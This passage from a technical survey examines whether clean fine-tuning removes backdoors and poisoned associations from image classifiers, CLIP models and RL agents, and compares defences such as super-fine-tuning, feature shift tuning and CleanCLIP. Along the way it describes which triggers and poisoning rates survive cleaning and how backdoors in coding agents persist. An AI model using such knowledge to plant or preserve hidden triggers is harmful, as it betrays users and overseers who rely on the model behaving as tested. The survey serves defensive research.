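A clean caption about sheep activates the same features as a poisoned one, but is paired with a picture of a sheep instead of an aeroplane. Training on the clean pair therefore produces a nonzero gradient, which is largest while the model still strongly matches sheep captions to aeroplanes.

A single weight would still move very slowly at a learning rate of 0.00001, but a large network spreads an association over many weights, which all move at once. Suppose the model gives the false match a score of 5, spread evenly over 10,000 active features of size 1, and the loss for a wrong match is $\log(1+e^{s})$. One step on a clean sheep example lowers each weight by up to 0.00001 and the total score by up to 0.1. After about 60 steps, the score reaches zero, where the model is undecided. Spreading a trigger over 10,000 weights would not help remove it,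 because each weight would still have a gradient of zero.

If only one training step in a hundred includes a sheep, the same repair takes about 6,000 steps. If none does, nothing directly corrects the association. So whether clean training contradicts an association depends on the clean data as well as the poison. An owner who knew the trigger could add stickered stop signs with the correct label, and training would then contradict the backdoor as it does the sheep association. Targeted poisoning of a single photograph lies between these cases. The photograph itself won't be in the clean data, but similar ones with correct labels may share many of its features.

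A poisoned association can survive clean training even if the clean data contain some trace of its trigger. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theoretical study of classifiers trained on partly poisoned data, finds that the classifier gets little signal to counteract the poison in directions where the clean data barely vary. The study doesn't cover later fine-tuning, but the same weak signal should make correction slow during that stage.

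### A proof that enough clean training works

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under its assumptions, clean fine-tuning brings a poisoned model as close as the owner likes to the model that clean data alone would have produced. This theorem seems to contradict the two-weight example.

Let $\alpha$ be the poisoning rate, $L_0$ the average loss on clean data and $L_p$ the average loss on poisoned data. The poisoned model minimises $\alpha L_p+(1-\alpha)L_0$, and the clean model minimises $L_0$ alone. The number of steps needed to bring the poisoned parameters within a distance $\epsilon$ of the clean ones is

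$$T=\frac{\alpha\,\gamma_p}{\epsilon\,\big(\alpha\sigma_p+(1-\alpha)\sigma_b\big)}$$

Here $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_p$ are the smallest curvatures of the clean and poisoned losses, and $\gamma_p$ is the largest curvature of the poisoned loss. If the two smallest curvatures are equal, $T$ is proportional to $\alpha$, so ten times the poisoning rate means ten times as many steps.

The proof needs all of the following:

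- Both losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction.
- Both losses are smooth, so their gradients can't change faster than some fixed rate.
- The parameters lie in a bounded convex set.
- The poisoned model is the exact minimum of the mixed loss.
- The attacker poisons the data once, and the later clean data come from the original distribution.
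- The owner uses stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/(\sigma_b t)$ at step $t$.
- The poisoned model starts more than $\gamma_b^2/\sigma_b^2$ away from the clean one, where $\gamma_b$ is the largest curvature of the clean loss. This condition appears only in the proof.

The convergence rate also seems to contain an error. The recursion that Li and colleagues use normally applies to the squared distance between the parameters, but they apply it to the distance itself. If they used the squared distance, the number of steps would grow with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$. The poisoned model would still converge to the clean one, but more slowly.

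The assumption that matters most is strong convexity. It requires some $\sigma>0$ such that, for any two settings of the parameters,

$$\big(\nabla L(\theta)-\nabla L(\theta')\big)\cdot(\theta-\theta')\ \ge\ \sigma\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert^2$$

Without weight decay, the clean loss has the same gradient for two versions of the sign classifier that differ only in $w_t$. The left side of the condition is therefore zero while the right side is positive, so the condition fails. Every value of $w_t$ fits the clean photographs equally well, so training leaves the weight where it started.

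Weight decay fixes this by adding a curvature of $\lambda$ in every direction, so the theorem applies. But with $\sigma_b=\lambda=0.2$, the required learning rate at the first step is 5, which is 500,000 times the rate in the example. That step sets the trigger weight to exactly zero but also discards all of the old content weight, so the procedure is closer to retraining from scratch than to ordinary fine-tuning.

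### Backdoors in networks under clean training

Li and colleagues also ran experiments on neural networks, whose losses are not convex. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In most tests, they trained a small image network on half of the data, with 10% of it poisoned, until the ASR was at least 99%. They then simulated an owner updating a deployed model as conditions change. In each of 15 updates, they rotated the digits by another 4° or shifted the colours of the photographs a little further, and trained the network on clean examples for five epochs (passes through the data).

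The team tried three triggers: a patch, a faint overlay and a subtle warp. All three backdoors weakened over the updates, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same. To compare the backdoors, the team counted how many updates each one went through before its attack success rate fell to 50%. This is a fairly lenient test of removal, because a backdoor that still works 40% of the time counts as removed.

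Backdoors from the original training usually lasted longer than those planted in the first update, and those with conspicuous triggers lasted longer than those with subtle ones. Bigger changes in the data made backdoors fade sooner. Training for 20 epochs per update instead of five usually helped remove them, but only slightly. A larger learning rate made far more difference.

Raising the poisoning rate from a low level made a backdoor last longer, as the theorem predicted. Past some point, contrary to the theorem, raising it further made the backdoor fade sooner, and at high enough rates the backdoor failed the 50% test after a single update. Li and colleagues leave the reason for later work.

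The experiments don't really test the theorem, which assumes that the data don't change. An experiment by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, comes closer to the theorem's conditions. They trained a network on poisoned CIFAR-10 photographs for ten epochs and then on only clean ones for 100. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, so the network was still learning a great deal, but the attack success rate for the patch trigger stayed at 100%.

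Li and colleagues had weakened the same type of backdoor with 75 epochs in total. The changing colours may explain the difference, because training had to change features that the network could otherwise have kept. This is only a plausible explanation, since the two teams also used different networks and training settings.

Networks can retain an association that later training doesn't exercise, even when no attacker planted it. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues added a small box to 60% of their CIFAR-10 training images, in a position that revealed the class. After they fine-tuned the network on 2,500 images without boxes at a small learning rate, it correctly classified 75.8% of box-free images but only 17.5% of images with a box in a random position. When they kept the box but swapped the picture behind it, the network gave the class that matched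 the box 90.1% of the time, a reliance that testing only on box-free images would not have revealed.

The result was different when every original training image had a box. That network had learned to ignore the pictures, so fine-tuning on box-free images had to change it substantially, even at a small learning rate. Backdoors might have disappeared sooner at very high poisoning rates for a similar reason, because a network that has learned less from clean images has more to relearn. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

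### Accidental interference

In the sign classifier, no clean example changes the trigger weight, and part of a real network can behave the same way. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described the mechanism in *Fine-Pruning* (2018). Many networks use neurons that output zero until their input passes a threshold. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean image, a small change to its incoming weights doesn't change its output, and its outgoing weights are multiplied by zero, so the gradients for both sets of weights are zero. *BAN* (2024) gives the same reason for the failure of ordinary clean fine-tuning.

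*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked the clean loss and the backdoor loss during fine-tuning. Even when fine-tuned on all the available clean samples, the model often stayed in a region where the backdoor loss was low, so a shortage of clean data can't fully explain why the backdoor survives.

But most triggers also pass through parts of the network that ordinary inputs use. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a simple case, a two-layer linear network

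$$f(x)=v\cdot Bx$$

where $B$ turns the input into features and $v$ combines them into an output. Let $u$ be a pattern orthogonal to every input in the clean data. Each gradient update to $B$ is built from those inputs, so $Bu$, the network's internal representation of the pattern, never changes. The pattern's effect on the output is $v\cdot Bu$, though, and that changes whenever $v$ does. If $u$ is a trigger, clean training can weaken it without ever encountering it. It can also strengthen it, since nothing steers the change in either direction.

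Kumar and colleagues found this kind of interference in a study of useful features, not backdoors. Across ten image datasets, fine-tuning the whole network gave an average accuracy of 85% on data like the fine-tuning set, compared with 83% for training only the last layer. On data unlike the fine-tuning set, full fine-tuning averaged 59% and last-layer training averaged 66%. Clean training had damaged abilities that the fine-tuning data didn't exercise. The same process can damage a backdoor, so an owner who relies on it should expect to lose some useful abilities too.

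The gradient formula for planting poison also describes its removal. With the clean-data gradient $g_c$ in place of the poisoned one, a training step changes the attacker's loss by roughly

$$-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_c$$

To a first approximation, a step of clean training raises the attacker's loss and weakens the backdoor if the gradients of the clean loss and the attacker's loss point in opposing directions. The step reinforces the backdoor if they point in similar directions and leaves it unchanged if they are orthogonal. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., 2026) uses this approximation to help explain why clean fine-tuning cut the ASR of three coding models from 100% to between 7% and 20%, but not to zero.

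Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a linear approximation of a network, clean training leaves the outputs on triggered inputs unchanged if the clean and backdoor gradients are exactly orthogonal. In their 100-epoch experiment the measured angle was about 73°, which they loosely count as nearly orthogonal even though its cosine is 0.3. For cases like this they derived an upper limit on the backdoor's loss after clean training, which grows with the square of the overlap between the two gradients. A small overlap therefore guarantees that a well-learned backdoor persists. An upper limit can't establish that clean training removes the backdoor when the overlap is large, although they draw that conclusion too.

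In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model requires training that pushes directly against the backdoor while staying orthogonal to the ordinary task. Clean examples aren't chosen to do either. Zhu and colleagues also note that the backdoor task and the ordinary task are not always strictly orthogonal in practice, so training on one can accidentally interfere with the other.

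Larger steps cause more of this interference because they move the shared parameters further. Lubana and colleagues found that a large learning rate ended their network's reliance on the box, but they warn that such rates can distort so much of what a network has learned that the original training loses its value.

### What experiments on cleaning should find

If this account is right, it has consequences that experiments can check:

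- Clean fine-tuning should quickly repair false links between ordinary concepts, as long as the clean data include those concepts. Against triggers it should work slowly and unevenly, and sometimes not at all.
- More clean data of the same kind should do little against a trigger. Larger steps, or data unlike the original training set, should do more, with a greater risk to the model's other abilities.
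- Gentle fine-tuning methods that preserve a model's existing features should tend to preserve its backdoors too.
- Examples that activate the trigger, or something close to it, and carry the right answer should work much faster than ordinary clean examples.
- Where training has lowered the ASR without removing the association, a few poisoned examples should bring the backdoor back more easily than they would plant it in a clean model. Zhu and colleagues report this pattern for three specialised cleaning methods. After brief retraining on data with a few poisoned samples, the ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while models that had never had the backdoor largely resisted the same treatment.

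The clearest evidence against the account would be if a few hundred small training steps on ordinary clean data removed patch backdoors from several different models without reducing accuracy, and the backdoors were no easier to plant again than they were the first time.

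## Fine-tuning an image model or encoder on clean data

To clean an image model by fine-tuning, the owner loads the poisoned parameters and continues training on clean examples, usually with the same loss as before. The owner must choose the data, the layers to train, the learning rate and when to stop. Most published tests of these choices date from 2022 to 2024 and use small networks and small images. Fine-tuning removed a false association within 50 steps in one test but barely weakened a backdoor in 100 epochs in another.

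### A false link that clean captions contradict

Yang and colleagues tried to clean the CLIP model that they had taught to return aeroplanes for captions about sheep. They trained it further on Visual Genome, using 540,378 captions for 94,313 images and a learning rate of 0.00001, which was also the starting rate when they poisoned it. By step 50, Hit@10 had dropped from 0.936 to 0.032, the same score CLIP had before any fine-tuning. Those 50 steps were less than 3% of an epoch, which was 2,110 steps. They covered 6,400 image-caption pairs at the stated batch size of 128, but the length of the epoch suggests a batch size of 256, which would make it 12,800 pairs.

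After the treatment, the model handled ordinary searches almost as well as a model fine-tuned only on clean data (Hit@10 of 0.954 compared with 0.971). The team also cleaned the model that confused boats with dogs, and it then did better on ordinary searches than the clean model (0.945 compared with 0.836).

They then compared three learning rates, each for five epochs:

| Learning rate | Hit@10 for aeroplanes | Average rank of the first aeroplane |
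|---|---|---|
| Before cleaning | 0.936 | 2.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0.048 | 41.7 |
| 0.0001 | 0.008 | 76.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.472 | 89.2 |

The last row looks as if half the poison survived the largest learning rate. More likely, that rate wrecked the model. The test collection has 25 aeroplanes among 500 images, so a random ordering would put at least one of them in the top ten about 40% of the time:

$$1-\binom{475}{10}\Big/\binom{500}{10}\approx 0.40$$

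An average rank of 89 also doesn't suggest that the link survived. Results for ordinary searches would have settled the question, but the comparison doesn't include them. An owner who tries several learning rates should measure both this rank and performance on ordinary searches.

This was an easy case for clean fine-tuning. The poison was introduced during a ten-epoch fine-tuning run on a CLIP model that could already recognize sheep. It had no trigger, and Visual Genome's captions about sheep directly contradict it.

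A backdoor in the same kind of model can be much harder to remove. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) reports that the ASR still averaged 94.17% after a backdoored CLIP image encoder was fine-tuned for three epochs on 30,000 clean photographs, at least seven times as many examples as Yang and colleagues needed. The researchers who developed CleanCLIP, a cleaning method for such models, also found that fine-tuning with the ordinary contrastive loss leaves triggers in place.

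### Which layers to train

Many people who download an encoder train only a small classifier on top of it. This takes little compute, but it can't repair the encoder. After an attack like BadEncoder, photographs containing the trigger keep the embeddings the attacker gave them, however long the classifier trains.

Training the whole network changes the embeddings too. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, compared this with training only the classifier, using an encoder poisoned with the BadEncoder method. They trained the encoder on CIFAR-10 and adapted it to STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes. The ASR was 99.8% when they trained only the classifier, but one epoch of training the whole network reduced it to 12.7% in about 15 seconds of GPU time. Sha and colleagues call this a zero-cost defence because many users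 already fine-tune the whole encoder to improve accuracy.

The result covers only one attack, and that attack didn't always work. When an encoder trained on STL-10 was adapted to CIFAR-10, the ASR was 0.2% even with only the classifier trainable, so there was nothing to remove. Training the whole network isn't always safe either. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes backdoors in downloaded encoders that stay dormant until a user fine-tunes the model.

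When a classifier was trained from the start on poisoned data, retraining only its final layer can work better than training the whole network. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested four backdoors on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. When the poisoning rate was high (at least 10% for most attacks), retraining only the final layer lowered every attack's success rate below 5% and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Training the whole network did slightly worse on both measures.

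The explanation seems to be where the network places triggered images among its features. Min and colleagues plotted the features that reach the final layer, for a backdoor whose trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole image. At a 10% poisoning rate, triggered images formed a cluster away from ordinary images of the target class. The final layer gave both groups the same label, and retraining it with large steps could change the label for triggered images without harming the target class. At a 1% poisoning rate, triggered images lay among the ordinary ones, much as they do after an attack like BadEncoder, so a new final layer could not easily separate them.

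An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't make this plot, so they can't tell whether the poison is arranged in a way that training only the final layer would remove.

### How large a learning rate

Sha and colleagues then tested classifiers with five different backdoors, each planted by poisoning 10% of the training data. In their transfer scenario, a user downloads a classifier, replaces its final layer and fine-tunes it for a new task. In their standalone scenario, the user keeps the classifier's original task and fine-tunes it only to remove the backdoor. The table gives one example from each scenario, including the encoder above.

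| Scenario | Backdoor and data | ASR before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Varying learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | BadEncoder, CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 99.8% | 12.7% after 1 epoch | Not needed |
| Transfer | Patch, CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 22.1% after 100 epochs | 9.6% within 3 epochs |
| Standalone | Faint overlay, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 97.8% after 100 epochs | 8.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning here means training the whole network at the learning rate of the original training. In the transfer example, most of the drop in ASR came early. The ASR was 37.8% after one epoch and stayed near 20% from the twentieth. The standalone example is harder because the clean data belong to the task that the network has already learned, so training on them tends to change the network little. Sha and colleagues consider an ASR of about 8% consistent with the model's behaviour on clean samples. That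 would make sense if they counted test images from the target class, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. The remaining percentages in the table therefore don't necessarily show a surviving backdoor.

The last column comes from a schedule that they call super-fine-tuning. They developed it after trying fixed learning rates on standalone models. At 0.0001, the ASR stayed high for 100 epochs. At 0.001, the backdoor faded gradually over the same period. At 0.1, it was gone within one epoch, but clean accuracy dropped as well. The schedule combines large and small rates:

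1. Start at a base rate of 0.0003.
2. Raise the rate in a straight line to a peak of 0.1, then bring it back to the base.
3. Repeat this for ten epochs.
4. Lower the peak to 0.001 and keep alternating for the remaining epochs.

At the peak, a step is more than 300 times as large as at the base for the same gradient. Steps of that size disturb much of what the network has learned, including the backdoor. The small steps in between restore accuracy on clean images but not the backdoor, because no clean image contains the trigger. In the standalone example, the cleaned classifier had 93.7% accuracy on clean images, and the procedure took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

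The defender had a lot of clean data in these tests, including a clean copy of the entire training set in the standalone scenario. With a random 20% of that set (10,000 images), the schedule still lowered the ASR of the overlay backdoor to 4.4%. With 10%, it had almost no effect, leaving the ASR at 95.4%.

That seems to conflict with the expectation that more clean data of the same kind does little against a trigger, but halving the dataset also halves the number of steps per epoch, including the large ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Larger steps made up for the missing data. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the overlay's ASR from 98.8% to 0.4% with 10% of the data. On CIFAR-10, the same change lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. An owner with few clean images may have to give up several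 points of accuracy to get the same protection.

Even after a large drop in attack success rate, some trace of the backdoor remained. Sha and colleagues could re-plant it in a cleaned model faster than in one that had never had it.

### What happens at low poisoning rates

A poisoning rate of 10% means 5,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, probably more than an attacker could insert into someone else's dataset. Min and colleagues therefore repeated their tests at lower poisoning rates. They gave the defender 2% of the original training set, about 1,000 clean images, and tried learning rates from 0.01 to 0.03 for the whole network and from 0.3 to 0.7 for the final layer.

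Both kinds of fine-tuning failed at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, or roughly 500 and 250 images. The last column of the table shows results for feature shift tuning, the paper's own method.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | ASR before | Final layer only | Whole network | Feature shift tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1% | 100% | 100% | 99.83% | 0.01% |
| Patch | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.07% | 0.02% |
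| Faint overlay | 1% | 98.12% | 98.98% | 82.36% | 0.19% |
| Faint overlay | 0.5% | 92.46% | 93.72% | 75.99% | 0.06% |
| Different for each image | 1% | 79.54% | 82.39% | 30.16% | 0.56% |
| Different for each image | 0.5% | 50.20% | 51.67% | 12.69% | 0.04% |
| Patch, correct labels | 1% | 99.16% | 99.98% | 94.83% | 0.30% |
| Patch, correct labels | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.96% | 1.71% |

Training the whole network lowered the average attack success rate across these eight cases from 89.94% to 74.36%, and average clean accuracy from 94.68% to 92.61%. The owner would have lost about two points of accuracy and still had most of the backdoors. The image-specific trigger is a partial exception, but it was already weak before cleaning.

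Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) also found that a smaller dose of poison can be harder to remove in *BackdoorBench*, a large public comparison of attacks and defences. After they fine-tuned on clean data amounting to 5% of the training set, the remaining ASR first rose and then fell sharply as the poisoning rate increased from 0.1% to 10%. Li and colleagues had also seen backdoors fade sooner at very high poisoning rates, but could not explain why.

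Wu and colleagues offer an explanation based on how well the backdoored network classified the clean fine-tuning images before fine-tuning. For the attack with correct labels, it got 99% of them right at a poisoning rate of 5%, and 92% at a rate of 10%. At 5%, the network had almost nothing to learn from the clean images, so fine-tuning hardly changed its weights. At 10%, it had more mistakes to correct, and correcting them disrupted the backdoor.

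This supports the idea that a network that has learned less from clean images has more to relearn, but the example is extreme. An attacker who keeps the labels correct can poison only images of the target class, which make up exactly 10% of CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the network has therefore never seen an unaltered image of that class, and the clean fine-tuning set directly contradicts what it learned. Other attacks leave most of the target class untouched at the same rate. For those attacks, Min and colleagues' account may matter more, in which triggered and ordinary images become harder to separate at low rates. The two accounts are compatible.

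### Feature shift tuning

If the problem is that triggered images share features with the target class, an owner can try to separate those features. Min and colleagues first tested two simple ways to do this. In the first, they reset the final layer to random weights and trained the whole network, which left an average ASR of 52.60% in the eight cases above. In the second, they froze the random final layer and trained only the earlier layers, so the features had to change to fit it. The average ASR was then 15.11%, but clean accuracy fell to 91.81% because the final layer couldn't adapt.

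Feature shift tuning keeps the pressure on the features but lets the final layer learn. It also starts from a random final layer, then trains the whole network to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(w^{\top}\phi_\theta(x),\,y)\big]+\alpha\,\langle w,\,w_{\text{old}}\rangle\qquad\text{with}\qquad \lVert w\rVert=\lVert w_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

Here $\phi_\theta(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$, $w$ for the new final-layer weights and $w_{\text{old}}$ for the poisoned ones. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second is the inner product of the new and old weights, which is smallest when they point in opposite directions. Fixing the length of $w$ prevents training from lowering the loss by making $w$ very large, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

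The old weights for the target class respond to features that clean and triggered images share. Once the new weights point in a different direction, the network can label clean images correctly only by shifting their features. Training on clean data does not push the features of triggered images to the same place, so the two groups separate.

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on clean data for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.01 reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 87.81% to 0.52% over 19 combinations of trigger and poisoning rate. Clean accuracy fell from 94.06% to 93.07%. With only 50 clean images, the overall ASR was still below 2%.

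The method worked less well on some other networks. On an older design whose classifier has several layers, it performed poorly until the team applied the penalty to all of those layers, after which the average ASR was 6.18%. On a larger pre-trained network and a 200-class dataset, the average ASR was just 0.19%, but clean accuracy dropped from 85.22% to 79.67%. The method also relies on a final classifier, so an owner who uses CLIP for image search couldn't apply it without modification.

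In the same experiments, the ASR of the two simpler variants rose again on road signs as training went on, as though the network was recovering its old features. Feature shift tuning didn't have this problem. Extra epochs don't always help with the simpler methods, so an owner who uses one should test more than one checkpoint.

### Differences between triggers

The poisoning rate turns out to be a poor guide on its own. In October 2026, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, reran part of BackdoorBench on CIFAR-10 at its usual poisoning rate of 10%. They counted a backdoor as cleared if its ASR ended at or below 5%. Plain fine-tuning cleared the patch in all 11 runs. They also tried four other triggers: a faint overlay, two patterns based on image frequencies, and artificial reflections. Against those, plain fine-tuning and two close relatives together cleared one case in 69. (The relatives were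 fine-pruning, which deletes little-used neurons before fine-tuning, and a method that uses a second network to guide the training.)

A subtle trigger isn't necessarily hard to remove. In 21 of 24 cases, the same three methods removed a trigger that slightly warps the image. Wu and colleagues had already noticed that most defences easily remove the patch but struggle with the overlay, so a defence tested only on patches has been tested on one of the easier triggers.

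The result also depends on how the attacker trained the model. Training normally ends with the learning rate close to zero. When Xu and colleagues kept it high throughout, the three methods cleared the patch in 15 of 33 cases instead of all 33. In a separate setup with 5% poisoning and a slightly different network, plain fine-tuning cleared it in one of eight runs and left an average ASR of 37%. Someone who downloads a checkpoint usually doesn't know the trigger, the poisoning rate or how the attacker trained the model, so they can't use these results to predict whether plain fine-tuning will work on it.

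### The cost in clean accuracy

Owners who check whether fine-tuning has harmed a model can easily misread the change in clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues ran each defence on a poisoned model and on a near-identical model with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. Fine-tuning lowered the patch-poisoned model's accuracy by 1.01 points and the other model's by 0.13, so most of the larger loss wasn't a general effect of fine-tuning. However, the poisoned model had also started about two points lower, and Xu and colleagues warn that the difference can't simply be attributed to removing the backdoor.

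Fine-tuning can also raise accuracy. For three of its attacks, including the warp, BackdoorBench had stopped training before the learning rate came down. Fine-tuning completed that training and raised the clean accuracy of the warp attack's control models, which had no backdoor, by about two points. When Xu and colleagues corrected the training schedule, fine-tuning slightly lowered accuracy instead. They found two papers on other defences that had presented gains of this kind as evidence that their methods do not reduce accuracy.

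If clean accuracy rises during fine-tuning, the owner can conclude only that the model had more to learn, not that the backdoor is gone. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), which studies backdoors written directly into a network's weights, also found that fine-tuning could restore clean accuracy quickly while the backdoor survived.

### Why the results can all be true

Sha and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning failed on the standalone overlay backdoor, even at a poisoning rate of 10%, so their results are closer to Min and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning fails than their title suggests. They succeeded with a schedule whose learning rate peaked at 0.1, more than three times the highest rate that Min and colleagues used on a whole network. Their successful tests also used at least ten times as many clean images. Neither team tried that schedule at a poisoning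 rate of 1%, so these results don't support citing it as a solution for low rates.

The studies still disagree about the overlay at a poisoning rate of 10%. Min and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning removed it, whereas Sha and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found that it usually didn't. Sha and colleagues used much smaller learning rates, which could explain their result. The reason for Xu and colleagues' result is less clear, though they used a slightly different network and BackdoorBench's standard settings.

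Yang and colleagues succeeded with a learning rate of only 0.00001. This doesn't contradict any of the above, because their poison had no trigger and their clean captions corrected it directly.

Gentle fine-tuning also failed against backdoors in a test outside image classification. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of what earlier agents saw, did and received as a reward. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, poisoned 10% of the record for each of four tasks, three with simulated robots and one that requires keeping a car in its lane. In the altered entries, a trigger appeared and a bad action earned a high reward. They trained agents with nine algorithms. When the trigger appeared every 20 time steps, the agents' average scores fell by between 17% and 39%, depending on the task.

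The team then fine-tuned the agents on the clean entries that the poisoned ones had replaced. They trained for a tenth of the original length and kept the other settings the same. With the trigger present, the agents' scores changed by 3.4%, 8.1%, −0.9% and 1.2% in the four tasks, so the backdoors were almost intact. These scores measure how well an agent performs, so they can't be compared directly with attack success rates.

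The poisoning rate was as high as in Sha and colleagues' tests, but the fine-tuning was much gentler. The clean entries came from the same source as the rest of the record, and none showed the actual reward for the bad action when the trigger is present. Gong and colleagues didn't test whether larger learning rates would have removed the backdoors, or how such rates would have affected the agents' driving.

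## Changing the fine-tuning objective to remove a trigger

Plain fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place, and a learning rate high enough to break the backdoor can also damage useful abilities. Researchers have therefore tried changing the objective of clean fine-tuning to weaken a backdoor even when the model's owner doesn't know the trigger.

Two early methods did this for image classifiers. Fine-pruning, from 2018, deletes the neurons that respond least to clean images and fine-tunes the rest. Neural attention distillation, from 2021, fine-tunes a copy of the poisoned network for a few epochs to serve as a teacher. The original network then trains on clean images while also learning to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher does. Fine-pruning can miss a backdoor that shares its neurons with ordinary images, and a briefly fine-tuned teacher may still have the backdoor.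 Both methods did very badly against overlays and reflections when Xu and colleagues reran BackdoorBench.

### CleanCLIP

For CLIP, plain fine-tuning means more contrastive training on clean image-caption pairs. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) tested this on a small model trained on Conceptual Captions with 1,500 poisoned pairs, or 0.05% of the data. Each poisoned image had a small patch of random noise and a caption about a banana. After ten epochs on 100,000 clean pairs, the model still classified 99.8% of patched photographs as bananas.

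They then added a second loss. For every image $j$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, the program makes an altered copy by changing its colours, for example, or distorting its shape. For every caption, it makes a copy with some words swapped, replaced or deleted. Let $u_j$ and $v_j$ be the embeddings of the image and the caption, and $\tilde u_j$ and $\tilde v_j$ those of the altered copies. The added loss is

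$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_j\cdot\tilde u_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_j\cdot\tilde u_k/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{v_j\cdot\tilde v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{v_j\cdot\tilde v_k/\tau}}\right]$$

and the training minimises

$$\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's usual loss and both weights are normally 1. This kind of training is self-supervised, because the right answer for each item is just its own altered copy.

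The backdoor ties something in images to something in captions. The added loss compares images only with images and captions only with captions, so each encoder has to organise its inputs without help from the other. A dog with a small patch is still mostly a picture of a dog, and its embedding should move back towards those of other dogs. The usual loss keeps the two encoders aligned with each other. The noise-patch results show that the method needs both parts:

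| Training on clean pairs | Zero-shot accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.06% | 99.94% |
| Usual loss only | 18.49% | 99.80% |
| Added loss only | 13.05% | 0.90% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.10% | 10.46% |

Bansal and colleagues also measured how far a trigger moves an image's embedding, this time using faint noise over the whole image as the trigger. The average squared distance, which can range from 0 to 4, was 1.62 in the poisoned model, 0.57 after CleanCLIP, and 0.40 in a model that had never seen the poison. This comparison is more informative than the ASR alone, and it suggests CleanCLIP undid most but not all of the trigger's effect.

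The method needs a fair amount of clean data. The ASR for the patch was 53% with 10,000 clean pairs and 50% with 50,000, and fell to 10.46% only with 100,000. Each run lasted ten epochs, so the largest dataset also meant ten times as many training steps as the smallest, and the drop could be due to more data, more training, or both. For the faint overlay and a subtle warp, training on 10,000 pairs was enough to lower the ASR to 5.9% and 0.16%.

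The ASR after fine-tuning also depended on the source of the clean pairs. With 100,000 pairs from MS COCO, a collection of carefully captioned photographs, the ASR for the patch was 29.31%. With the same number of pairs from SBU Captions, a collection of photographs and captions from the web, it was 2.5%. Zero-shot accuracy fell to about 15% in both cases.

Someone who needs only a classifier can instead fine-tune the image encoder on labelled images. Bansal and colleagues did this to the poisoned encoder with 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each class, and the ASR for the patch dropped to 0%. The resulting model had 40.86% accuracy, more than twice the zero-shot figure. But it can only sort images into 1,000 fixed classes and no longer uses captions, so this isn't a cure for someone who wants CLIP for image search or for classes chosen later. The learning rate was also ten times CleanCLIP's,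 so the labels may not be the only reason the ASR fell. With five photographs per class, the ASR was also 0%, but accuracy was only 12.43%, lower than the poisoned model's zero-shot accuracy.

### Models that CleanCLIP can't clean

Including the added loss when training on the poisoned data did not prevent the backdoor in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where the patch still had an ASR of 90.72%. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (Verma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) found that using the loss in pre-training also makes the backdoor harder to remove later. This matters in practice because several improved versions of CLIP use such a loss in pre-training to raise accuracy.

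Verma and colleagues trained models on three million and six million captioned images, with 0.05% of the pairs poisoned, and chose models with similar accuracy to make the comparison fair. All had an ASR above 99%. They then ran CleanCLIP for 20 epochs on 100,000 clean pairs, using at least eight learning rates, and checked the models after every epoch. The last column shows the highest accuracy among models whose ASR was 5% or less.

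| Pre-training loss | Training pairs | Accuracy before | Best accuracy once clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 3 million | 16.00% | 16.49% |
| Usual loss | 6 million | 23.76% | 24.04% |
| Usual plus self-supervised | 3 million | 17.04% | 14.16% |
| Usual plus self-supervised | 6 million | 23.86% | 13.05% |

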